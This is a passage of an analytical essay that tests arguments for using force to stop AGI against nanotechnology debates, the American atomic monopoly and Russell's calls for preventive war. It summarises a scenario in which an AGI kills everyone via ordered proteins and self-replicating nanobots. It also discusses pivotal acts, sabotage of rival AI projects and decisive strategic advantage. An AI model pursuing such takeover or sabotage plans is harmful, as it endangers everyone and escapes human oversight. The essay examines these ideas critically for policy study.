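| Defence | Nothing would stop them at first, but shields could do so later |
| Last resort | National bans fail, and nobody could verify a worldwide one |
| Enforcer | The democracies, if they keep their lead |

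Drexler differs from Yudkowsky most on defence. He pointed out that immune systems and police forces usually withstand attack because they fight on home ground with more resources than the attacker. He also thought that AI might let the leader do a million years of engineering in one year. He therefore concluded that the leader should build a defence, not that it should stop everyone else's research.

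In practice the two plans would be more alike than they sound. Drexler wrote that the shields "need not sit idle while dangerous weapons are amassed", so they would destroy some weapons before anyone used them. He was unsure who would win an open arms race between two powers with assemblers. He expected the leading force to prevent such a race by using its temporary but overwhelming advantage to keep its opponents from catching up. This was a prediction rather than a recommendation, but it is hard to reconcile with his advice to threaten nobody. The shields would also be much less reliable if the leader let its opponents catch up. A leader that uses a brief lead to protect itself permanently from everyone else comes close to performing a pivotal act.

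Drexler intended that his objections to force also cover AI. His objection about verification is weaker today, because training the most capable models takes large clusters that inspectors can find. His doubt that anyone could trust the conqueror applies equally to a company with an AGI.

### Giving the research up

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took Drexler's fears seriously but thought active shields would themselves be too dangerous to build. In an essay for *Wired* in April 2000, he called instead for "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large programme, but he feared that these technologies would let small groups or individuals cause mass destruction using knowledge alone.

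Joy accepted the spread and ruin premises, but he proposed inspections and a code of conduct for scientists rather than force. He hoped the treaties against nuclear and biological weapons would serve as models. Drexler's objection about verification is a strong reply, especially since the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons treaty for years. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid answered Joy in a chapter of *The Invisible Future*. They recalled that Einstein and Oppenheimer were among those who worried early about nuclear technology, and they did not dismiss Joy as a Luddite. But they thought he had left out how societies respond to a new technology and change its course.

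### Whether replicators could hide

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, examines how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere. Breaking down living matter and rebuilding it as machines releases heat, which he assumed to be about 100 megajoules per kilogram. The total heat depends only on the amount of matter, so replicators that work twice as fast release heat at twice the rate. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he took to be near the limit of immediate detection, would need about 20 months to finish, and faster ones would be easier to notice.

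Freitas concluded that, in every scenario he had examined, careful monitoring could detect the replicators early enough for people to respond. He recommended infrared satellites to look for hot spots, research into defences, and an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life made from non-biological hardware. His calculation is a good reason to doubt that grey goo could take the world by surprise. But detection alone would not stop the replicators, and the defences he wanted did not exist.

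The calculation also has little bearing on machines designed to kill people rather than to eat the biosphere. If a milligram of machines could kill one person, enough to kill everyone on Earth would weigh eight tonnes. By Freitas's figure, making them would release as much energy as a large power station generates in 13 minutes. No satellite would detect that energy if it were spread around the world.

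### The danger changes shape

By 1992 Drexler had decided that manufacturing did not need tiny self-replicating machines. He and Chris Phoenix made the case in a 2004 paper, announced that year in the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*. A desktop factory full of fixed molecular machinery could make the parts for another factory, so production could still double repeatedly. But the factory couldn't move around, and it would depend on people for power, instructions and specially prepared chemicals, so it couldn't replicate out of control.

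Phoenix and Drexler still thought someone could build a runaway replicator, but only through a deliberate and difficult effort. They were more worried that factories like these could turn out huge numbers of ordinary, non-replicating weapons and set off an arms race. Drexler had already raised this concern in a 1991 book he co-wrote. The book's answer, in Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, was a clear yes on whether people of goodwill could use nanotechnology safely, but "an apprehensive maybe" on whether the world could keep the peace.

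In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the British government. They found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and they advised regulators to focus on whether tiny manufactured particles, such as those already in some sunscreens, might be toxic. This was sensible advice at the time, but the report did not show that assemblers were impossible.

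### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that machines that build molecules atom by atom were impossible for two reasons. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold every atom near the reaction site, and there would not be room for all the "fingers" it needed. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atoms they held would stick to them.

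Drexler replied in a published exchange in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already bring molecules together in the right positions without gripping every atom. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler's designs were supposed to work without water, so the question was whether machines could control reactions without it.

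Drexler, defending his own ideas in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), claimed that Smalley had refuted only absurd notions from the popular press. That year, a National Research Council committee concluded that researchers could make theoretical calculations of how molecular manufacturing systems would perform but could not predict their performance with confidence, and it called for experiments. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, later reviewed the field and found no consensus on whether the technology was feasible.

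Experiments have begun to answer Smalley. In May 2026, Megan Cowie and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies in Canada reported using a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can manipulate single atoms, to bond pairs of carbon atoms to sites they had prepared on a silicon surface. One pattern contained nine pairs, according to Future Timeline (2026). *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on this research, argues that the work addresses the debate's central question of whether machines can reliably control reactions outside the water-based chemistry of life.

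The result counts against the claim that such control is impossible in principle, but it is still very far from a factory. Drexler expected a 10-kilogram factory to make 10 kilograms of products within hours, and 10 kilograms of carbon contain about 5 × 10^26 atoms.

### If someone had used force in 1990

In 1990, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Someone who had read Drexler could easily have believed that assemblers were coming soon, and many people who knew the subject did believe it for years. In a 1999 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler's date was about 2013 and that his own guess was no later than 2010. In the 2000s, a group of researchers tried to design a molecular factory, which they hoped to sell by 2030.

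*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) recounts that that project produced many calculations but had only one experimental team. The team spent ten months trying to work with diamond, obtained a few blurred images of its surface, and switched to silicon. The author, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, guessed that molecular factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they ever came, assuming that AI would not greatly speed up the work. The 2026 experiments have made part of this account out of date, since it described placing even one pair of carbon atoms as too hard.

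Suppose a government had decided in 1990 to stop nanotechnology everywhere. Since ordinary biochemistry leads towards it, the government would have had to interfere with protein engineering, DNA synthesis and the new microscopes. More than 35 years later, it would have prevented no catastrophe, because nobody could have caused one with nanotechnology.

The earlier rule for weighing force can include this kind of mistake. Let *a* be the chance that the technology arrives while the enforcement lasts, *r* the chance that it then causes ruin, and *s* the share of that risk that force removes. The cut in risk is then

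*Δp* = *a* × *r* × *s*.

About 5.3 billion people were alive in 1990. If enforcement would kill 10 million people and forgo benefits equivalent to another 50 million lives, as in the earlier example, force had to cut the risk by about 1.1 percentage points to be justified. Suppose two people accept all five premises, agree that *r* is 20 per cent and *s* is a half, and disagree only about the date. The one who puts *a* at 90 per cent would expect force to cut the risk by 9 points and would favour it, while the one who puts *a* at 5 per cent would expect a cut of half a point and oppose it.

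### Timing and the rest of the forecast

If assemblers appear in 2060 and prove as dangerous as Drexler feared, his premises will have been true and only his dates wrong, so a late arrival would not refute the form of the argument. But the premises don't include when the capability will arrive, and force kills people as soon as somebody uses it. Anyone who wants to act now therefore needs a further premise, that the danger is close enough to make waiting riskier than acting.

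Waiting is safe if people can expect clear signs well before the danger arrives. A government could have waited until some laboratory had built a working machine out of parts it had assembled itself. Drexler feared that the final steps might be very quick, and thought a one-day lag could be fatal. But there were many earlier steps to watch for, and most still haven't happened.

The case for stopping AGI is stronger on timing. Nobody in 1990 had built any part of an assembler, whereas AI systems already do a good deal of skilled intellectual work. Forecasts of AGI's arrival are therefore much less likely to be wrong by several decades. This doesn't strengthen the ruin premise, since a technology can arrive on time and still be less dangerous than people expected.

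The fear of grey goo was also wrong about more than timing. Drexler's later research showed that nanotechnology did not need the machines most likely to cause an accident. A government that banned the whole field in 1990 would have stopped him from learning this, or at least made it harder. It would have kept guarding against runaway replicators when an arms race was the more serious danger.

Yudkowsky first responded to the danger of nanotechnology by trying to speed up AI, not by calling for force. In his 1999 essay he wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" and wanted superintelligence to arrive first. Ben Garfinkel discusses the essay in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). As he understands it, this view was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to build AGI. Yudkowsky's mistaken forecast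 about nanotechnology thus led him to try to hasten AGI, which he now expects to kill everyone. His small group never came close to succeeding, but a better-funded one might have done harm without attacking anybody.

Garfinkel takes the episode as evidence that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence. He admits that he picked his examples to make this point and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 at the time. Yudkowsky has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. One critic replied in the discussion collected in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. That is a good reason to keep reading such a person, but not to adopt their probabilities. The failed forecast should lower confidence in Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that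 AGI is dangerous, which many other researchers believe for their own reasons.

### Nanotechnology in *AGI ruin*

Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology in two of the main examples in *AGI ruin*, the machines that would burn all the GPUs and the illustration of how an AGI could kill everyone. In the second, the AGI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades or bribes somebody to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that copy themselves, spread through the air, enter people's blood and strike everyone at once.

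Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not as a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote forecasts of AI progress, made a related point in reply to titotal, arguing that the slow progress of human scientists matters less than whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful molecular factory, but only about a 5 per cent chance of one made of diamond-like material. In response, titotal argued that experiments would be the bottleneck, because human laboratory workers are slow and an automated laboratory would also take years to build. Both admitted that they were guessing.

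An AGI might be able to kill everyone without nanotechnology, for example with an engineered pandemic. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that it would still need robots able to keep its hardware running without people. Building enough robots takes factories, mines and power stations, which people could notice and perhaps attack. Without nanotechnology, it is therefore harder to believe that an AGI could win before anyone had time to respond, and the ruin premise needs another explanation of how it would.

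The enforcer premise is also weaker without nanotechnology. If no AGI can build machines that hunt down every GPU, a company with a safe AGI would need another way to stop its rivals, such as sabotaging their computers or persuading governments to act. Someone who doubts nanotechnology should therefore worry somewhat less about a sudden massacre and also expect less from a pivotal act.

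## Who could stop everyone else: the atomic monopoly and decisive strategic advantage

Nobody has ever had an assembler, but the United States alone had atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. During those years, generals, journalists and at least one famous philosopher argued that America should use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, by threats if possible and by war if necessary. This episode is the closest historical parallel to the proliferation argument, so it is the best test of the enforcer premise, which holds that one actor could stop all the others while doing less harm than the catastrophe would.

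### The offer to share control

The American government tried negotiation first. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the consultants did not trust inspection alone to keep countries from making bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own all the world's uranium and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the consultants wrongly believed could be made useless for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs as the final step.

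Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to present the plan, made it tougher. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946 (Williams, 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment," possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, with nothing comparable required of the United States.

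Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. The order of the steps meant that the United States could have learned the Soviet Union's secrets and then withdrawn, keeping its own bombs. Many American officials did not want to give up the monopoly, which they expected to last much longer than it did. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that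 he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

The failure gives the last-resort premise some support, since governments had seriously tried to negotiate a treaty without reaching agreement. But the failure didn't show, in 1947, that no treaty could ever work. In 1968 most of the world began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required far less than Baruch had proposed.

### The people who wanted a war

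A country starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to become more dangerous later, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers an attack that is about to happen. Zaidi and Dafoe name Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay as American generals who favoured force during the atomic monopoly. The military analyst George Eliot wanted to make Moscow choose between accepting the Baruch Plan and facing atomic attacks on its atomic plants. The political scientist James Burnham preferred subversion, followed by air strikes if that failed.

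The idea also reached the president officially. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1947 report by the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. The board wanted a new definition of aggression, so that American forces could strike before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forwarded the report to Truman and marked the paragraphs containing this proposal for his attention. They acknowledged that the decision was political but did not argue against the proposal.

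Truman never adopted the policy. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." After the Soviet test, Air War College head Orvil Anderson recommended a preventive war in a 1950 interview, and the chief of the Air Force relieved him of his post.

Historians disagree about how close this came to being policy. Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars realised, though two reviewers for H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, thought he took this too far. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that the United States held back mainly because of a moral aversion to starting a war, though it presents this only as probable. Zaidi and Dafoe give more weight to practical matters. The public was tired of war, and officials thought they could contain Soviet expansion by other means. Officials were also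 in no hurry because they expected the monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before 1965, if ever.

This last reason is a problem for the proliferation argument, because an enforcer has to act while it is far ahead, which is also when its rivals look least threatening.

### What Russell said

The most surprising advocate was Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He wanted a world government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapons, and he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle. The statements below come from *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994), except the one in *Cavalcade*, which is quoted in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984).

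| Date | Occasion | What Russell said |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Private letter | An American war on Russia could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it |
| October 1945 | Article in *Cavalcade* | If Russia would not join a confederation, a reason for war "would not be difficult to find" |
| November 1945 | Speech in the House of Lords | Russia would accept international control if somebody put the case convincingly |
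| December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | An alliance should tell Russia to join or face war, and Russia would probably join |
| March 1948 | Article in the *New Leader* | The West should make the threat, but he had "no opinion" on whether Russia would give way |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille | "I do not think the Russians will yield without war" |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | If Russian aggression continued, war before Russia had the bomb would be better than war afterwards, and either would be better than submission |

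In his letter to the American psychiatrist Marseille, Russell expected a war to leave Western Europe lost to civilization "for centuries" but thought it would still be worthwhile.

Russell's later accounts conflict. In 1951 he admitted in print that he had once hoped threats would make the Russians accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter in 1954. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." In his autobiography he wrote that he had forgotten.

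Perkins finds it hard to believe that Russell forgot, given how often he had made the proposal, and suspects that Russell wanted to draw attention away from the letter. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, thinks years of hostile questions wore Russell down until he confessed to more than he had said.

They also disagree about what the proposal was. Perkins calls it a conditional form of preventive war, less warlike than most critics suppose, because until 1948 Russell expected the Soviet Union to give way. Blitz denies that it was preventive war at all. He compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession, without wanting an execution. Lackey argues that the condition hardly matters, because the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty. Perkins thinks this is unfair, since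 Russell would have taken away only the right to arm and make war.

Perkins and Blitz are right that Russell did not want a war, at least in public. But anyone who proposes a threat is responsible for what happens if it fails, and Russell knew this. He told the BBC that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Suppose the war would have killed 10 million people. An 80 per cent chance that Stalin would give way meant 2 million expected deaths from the threat, while a 20 per cent chance meant 8 million. Russell's growing pessimism in 1948 should therefore have made him much more reluctant to recommend the threat.

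Russell might also have made Stalin less likely to yield. Blitz points out that Russell never answered the American diplomat George Kennan, who had warned that threats could leave the Soviet leaders unable to back down even when that was the sensible thing to do. In another 1948 article, Russell ranked a peaceful division of the world into two blocs as the best possible outcome, and an early war that America won as the second best. He thought the peaceful division unlikely, but it is roughly what happened for the next forty years.

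John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to create game theory, apparently supported attacking the Soviet Union without conditions. He is supposed to have said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow ..." Blitz traces the quotation from William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma* to an earlier book by Steve Heims, and from there to an article by Clay Blair in *Life* magazine, published in February 1957, the month von Neumann died. The article is reasonable evidence of his opinion, but it doesn't establish that he held it before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

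### Whether it would have worked

When Russell's audience at Westminster School asked how he knew the war would be short, he said that people who knew had told him. They were probably wrong, because the United States had very few bombs. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993), and the higher ones from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

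| Year | Bombs, official figure | Bombs, Gartner's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The government kept these numbers so secret that its own war planners did not know them. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a 1947 plan called Broiler that would have dropped 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities. The planners assumed at least 100 bombs would be available, about twice as many as existed in June 1948.

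Delivering the bombs would have been just as difficult. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command had only 22 bombers that could carry them, and some targets were too far away for the crews to fly home. According to Lackey, nearly half of the command's bombers failed to take off in exercises that year. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, no bomber completed its mission as planned.

The Americans also did not know where to aim. The Air Force had a list of some 4,000 industrial targets in the Soviet Union, but much of its information was out of date, and the United States had no spies inside the country before 1949. It got many of its facts by interviewing former soldiers who had fought there. The most important targets for stopping the Soviet bomb were the atomic plants, which Zaidi and Dafoe say were far apart and hard to attack.

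The Soviet Union could have retaliated without atomic bombs. By 1948 it had 175 divisions of its own and 75 from Eastern Europe, against fewer than 20 Western ones. The Harmon report, an American study from 1949, considered an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. According to Gentile, it concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and might make the Soviet people more willing to fight. The attack would not have stopped the Red Army from marching west. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that a general war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, perhaps millions of people in allied countries, and tens of thousands of American soldiers.

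Even a successful strike would only have delayed the Soviet bomb, unless the Americans had occupied the country. Soviet scientists would still have known how to build one, and their government would have had a much stronger reason to want it. Suppose that once both sides had atomic bombs, there was a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that would kill 500 million people. Each year of delay would then save 5 million expected lives, so a preventive war that killed 10 million would have had to delay the bomb by more than two years to save more people than it killed. If the yearly chance was 0.1 per cent, the delay would have had to exceed twenty years.

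The enforcer premise was therefore probably false in 1948, though in some respects it was close to true. The American stockpile more than tripled the following year. If the United States had made an all-out effort to build bombs and train crews from 1945, and had had better intelligence, it might have been able to wreck the Soviet programme. It would then have had to keep wrecking it, and do the same to every other country that tried to build a bomb.

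### Judging from a world that was lucky

Hardly anyone now wishes that Truman had taken the generals' advice. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so a preventive war would seem to have killed millions for nothing. But we are judging from a world in which things went well. The two sides came close to nuclear war by accident more than once. If one of those accidents had started a war that killed 500 million people, the survivors might well wish that people had listened to Russell.

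This reply is correct about the risk, since one peaceful outcome is compatible with either a 5 or a 50 per cent chance of war. But it does not justify force, because much of the case against force never depended on the outcome. In 1948, an official with the secret figures could have worked out that the United States had too few bombs, no reliable list of targets and no way to defend Western Europe. Russell lacked those figures, so he was urging a government to use power he could not confirm it had. People who want the leading AI company to stop all the others usually cannot confirm that it has the power to do so either.

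The outcome is also good evidence against the claim that the only choices were an early war, a worse war later, or submission. Perkins notes that Russell himself had described another choice in October 1945, in which the United States would keep its bombs and promise to protect any country that joined it and did without bombs of its own. Russell thought this would be less effective than a world government but still likely to keep the peace, and NATO later adopted something like it.

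That alternative worked partly because the threat of retaliation deterred the Soviet leaders, who did not want to die. Such a threat would be useless against an AGI of the kind Yudkowsky fears. A defender of the proliferation argument can therefore accept that Truman was right and still want somebody to stop unsafe AGI. But they have to explain how the enforcer would succeed where the United States would probably have failed.

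### Why AGI might do what the bomb could not

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to dominate the world. He discusses the American atomic monopoly as a possible example. The United States could have built up its arsenal and destroyed any rival programme, or bargained for a world government that alone had atomic bombs. The Baruch Plan was an attempt at the second.

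Whether AGI would provide such an advantage depends largely on how fast it improves. An atomic bomb does not help anyone build the next one, but an AGI could do AI research, so a small lead might grow. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and both sides' AI improves at the same rate. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is only about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Bostrom therefore thought that a very fast takeoff would probably leave one project in control, and a slow one would leave several.

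An AGI might also supply what the Air Force lacked.

| What the United States lacked in 1948 | What an AGI might provide |
|---|---|
| Enough bombs | Millions of copies of itself, as long as there were chips to run them |
| A way to reach the targets | Attacks through computer networks |
| Knowledge of where the targets were | Automated spying on every large computing cluster |
| A way to stop a programme without killing millions | Sabotage of data, chips and power supplies |

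The last row matters most for the enforcer premise. The harm of enforcing would have been enormous in 1948 because the only available weapon destroyed cities. If a company could ruin its rivals' training runs without hurting anyone, *H* in the rule for weighing force could be small.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work. The leading AI companies are only months apart, whereas the American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months. Rivals can also steal the technology. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project copied American bomb designs, and a thief who copied an AGI's weights would have the whole system, not just instructions for building one.

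Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. The leader would be trying to dominate countries that could destroy its cities, so its AGI would have to find and disable their submarines, mobile missiles and bombers almost all at once. A government that expected to lose its weapons might use them first. An AGI that could disarm every nuclear state without a failure is imaginable, but it would have to be far more capable than one that could do most intellectual work. The leader would need time to develop the more capable AGI, and its rivals could attack its computers in the meantime.

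### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, bases a policy on this last problem. They expect that if one great power tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, the others would sabotage the project, because they would lose everything if it succeeded and might be no better off if its builders lost control of it. Knowing this, no state would try. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches its nuclear missiles because both would be destroyed.

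A state could begin sabotage quietly, by having spies or insiders corrupt a training run so that the model came out worse than expected. If that failed, it could hack the data centre or its power supply, and then bomb the data centre. To keep such attacks from turning into a general war, Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection of one another's projects. They think this standoff already exists, at least in outline.

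The great advantage of their plan over Yudkowsky's pivotal act is that nobody has to win. Several states could each stop the others without being strong enough to rule them. They also meant to warn Americans who wanted a new Manhattan Project for AI that China would notice such a project and have strong reason to attack it.

In March 2025, three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned whether the threat would work, objecting that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state would have to carry out sabotage in advance, based on a guess about what a rival's computers were about to do.

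The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem. A state that misses the signs will act too late, and one that misreads them will attack for no reason. Misreadings could be common. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year. Suppose spies would notice a real bid 80 per cent of the time, and would mistake ordinary work for a bid 10 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of their alarms would then be false.

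David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, argues that if states wait until AI is rapidly improving itself, they may have only weeks to notice, agree on what they have seen and act, so he would draw the line much earlier. But a ban on systems well short of AGI would also cover much of what AI companies now sell, and states are less likely to risk a war to enforce it. Hendrycks has replied that deterrence never required perfect knowledge, and that AI companies keep secrets so badly that rivals can follow their progress fairly well.

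He may be right about the secrets, but it is unclear how much damage sabotage would do. Two rounds of bombing apparently set Iran's nuclear programme back by only about half a year, even though it relied on a few large plants. An AI company can keep copies of its models and algorithms in many places. Repeated sabotage could still gain time for a treaty, but it is a poor way to prevent AGI for good. Each attack also risks a wider war, so the risk grows with every year the standoff lasts.

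### The harm done by planning to use force

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that intending to use force does harm even before anyone uses it. He imagined an institution that plans to build AGI and then forcibly shut down every other project by hacking, destroying hardware, manipulating the public or making threats. Other institutions would have good reason not to trust it or work with it. Its own staff would start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If it built something powerful, it would be under pressure to act quickly, before its competitors could defend themselves. Rivals who learned of the plan would have another reason to build AGI first.

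The years of monopoly provide some evidence for this. In September 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly told his Soviet counterpart that he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket" unless the talks moved faster, as Battle recounts. The Soviet Union had already sped up its bomb project after Hiroshima. It refused to compromise on inspection partly because it feared that inspectors would help the Americans plan an attack. Talk of preventive war may therefore have made a treaty, the better alternative, harder to get. Still, Stalin would almost certainly have built the bomb even without such talk, so the threats were at most part of the cause.

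The obvious reply to Critch is that companies are already racing to build AGI for money and prestige, and would probably not slow down if everyone promised not to use force. This weakens his point about racing but not his point about trust, because a company that plans to disable its rivals cannot honestly ask them to share safety research or accept a joint pause. Keeping the plan secret would preserve the rivals' trust only until someone left the company and talked.

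Another reply, in the spirit of *AGI ruin*, is that preventing extinction is worth bad relations. This is true if the act would work and nothing gentler would. Critch thinks there is a gentler option. A laboratory with a powerful and safe AI could use it to show governments how dangerous the technology is, and leave it to them to stop the others. Yudkowsky expects governments to respond badly or too late, and the failure of the Baruch Plan, less than a year and a half after everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, somewhat supports this view. But a laboratory that cannot persuade any government is also likely to be wrong about something, and acting alone would exclude the people who might have pointed out its mistake.

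Critch's objection is weakest against force that upholds a rule everyone can obey. If a state says it will bomb any data centre above an agreed limit, including its own allies', its rivals can stay safe by keeping below the limit. They have no such assurance if the state means to stop everybody except itself. The Acheson-Lilienthal report differed from Russell's ultimatum in the same way, although Baruch's version of the plan had already blurred the difference by making the first step one-sided.

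### Too weak to enforce or too strong to trust

The enforcer therefore needs a decisive advantage, because otherwise its rivals can hide, retaliate or start again, and force fails as it probably would have in 1948. But if it has that advantage, nobody can stop it from doing whatever else it likes. Truman's example is only partly comforting, since the power he held back from using was smaller than it looked. The enforcer the argument requires would have to use its advantage against everyone else at least once, and then either give it up or be trusted with it for ever.

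Suppose that a pivotal act would remove a 10 per cent chance of extinction but carry a 20 per cent chance that whoever performed it would impose a permanent tyranny. The act is then worthwhile only if such a tyranny would be less than half as bad as extinction. People disagree about that comparison, and those who would live under the tyranny would have had no say in the decision to act. The 20 per cent is invented, but putting it near zero requires great faith in a company's board or a country's next few presidents.

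The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed putting the dangerous plants under an international authority and spreading them across countries so that no country could dominate the rest. This would have avoided the danger of a single ruler by having no enforcer. If a country had seized the plants on its soil, the authority could not have stopped it, and the other countries would have had to seize theirs and build their own bombs. That would have been a reasonable safeguard against a weapon that takes months to make and that rivals can deter, but it would not protect anyone from an AGI that escaped its builders' control before other countries knew it existed.

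## What survival so far does and does not show

Critics who cite reactors, gene splicing and encryption assume that the world was right not to stop these technologies. Their main evidence is that no catastrophe followed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because there have been few real tests and some of the dangers remain.

### Reading a clean record

Suppose that people have feared that each of twenty technologies would devastate civilization, and that none of them has. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as

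(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

where *n* is the number of trials so far and *s* is the number in which it happened. With no catastrophe in twenty trials, the chance for the next technology is 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent. The rule never gives zero, because it assumes that every probability was equally likely before the first trial.

By the usual statistical standard, a record of twenty technologies without a catastrophe is good evidence only against risks higher than about 14 per cent per technology. If each technology had a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of the twenty did would be (1 − *p*)^20, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent. With the invented figures used earlier, force against AGI was justified if it cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. We would need about 400 cases without a catastrophe to show, from the record alone, that a new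 technology's risk was below 0.75 per cent.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent and that the next technology is like the last twenty. The second assumption matters more. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, uses counts of patents and scientific papers to estimate that people have made more than 500 million inventions and discoveries. If AGI is one more of these, its chance of ending civilization under Laplace's rule is less than 1 in 500 million. Tabarrok warns against reading the figure this way, since an invention that ended civilization would not be an average one.

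Feared technologies are a better comparison, but they are a mixed group. Encryption could not have killed everyone, so its harmless spread is no evidence about technologies that could. Nobody has built an assembler or a mirror bacterium, so our survival so far doesn't show that either is safe. People used several of the others only with precautions. We know what happened when biologists spliced genes under containment, but not what would have happened without it. This partly helps the critics, because most of those precautions did not involve force.

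Nuclear war is a more useful test. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, about 80 years ago.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

Eighty years of peace are strong evidence against a yearly risk of war of 10 per cent, but only weak evidence against a risk of 1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Yet over the next 80 years, a yearly risk of 1 per cent gives a 55 per cent chance of war, compared with 8 per cent for a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. The real risk has also varied from year to year, so a quiet decade is weak evidence about the risk during a crisis.

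### Histories that nobody is left to write

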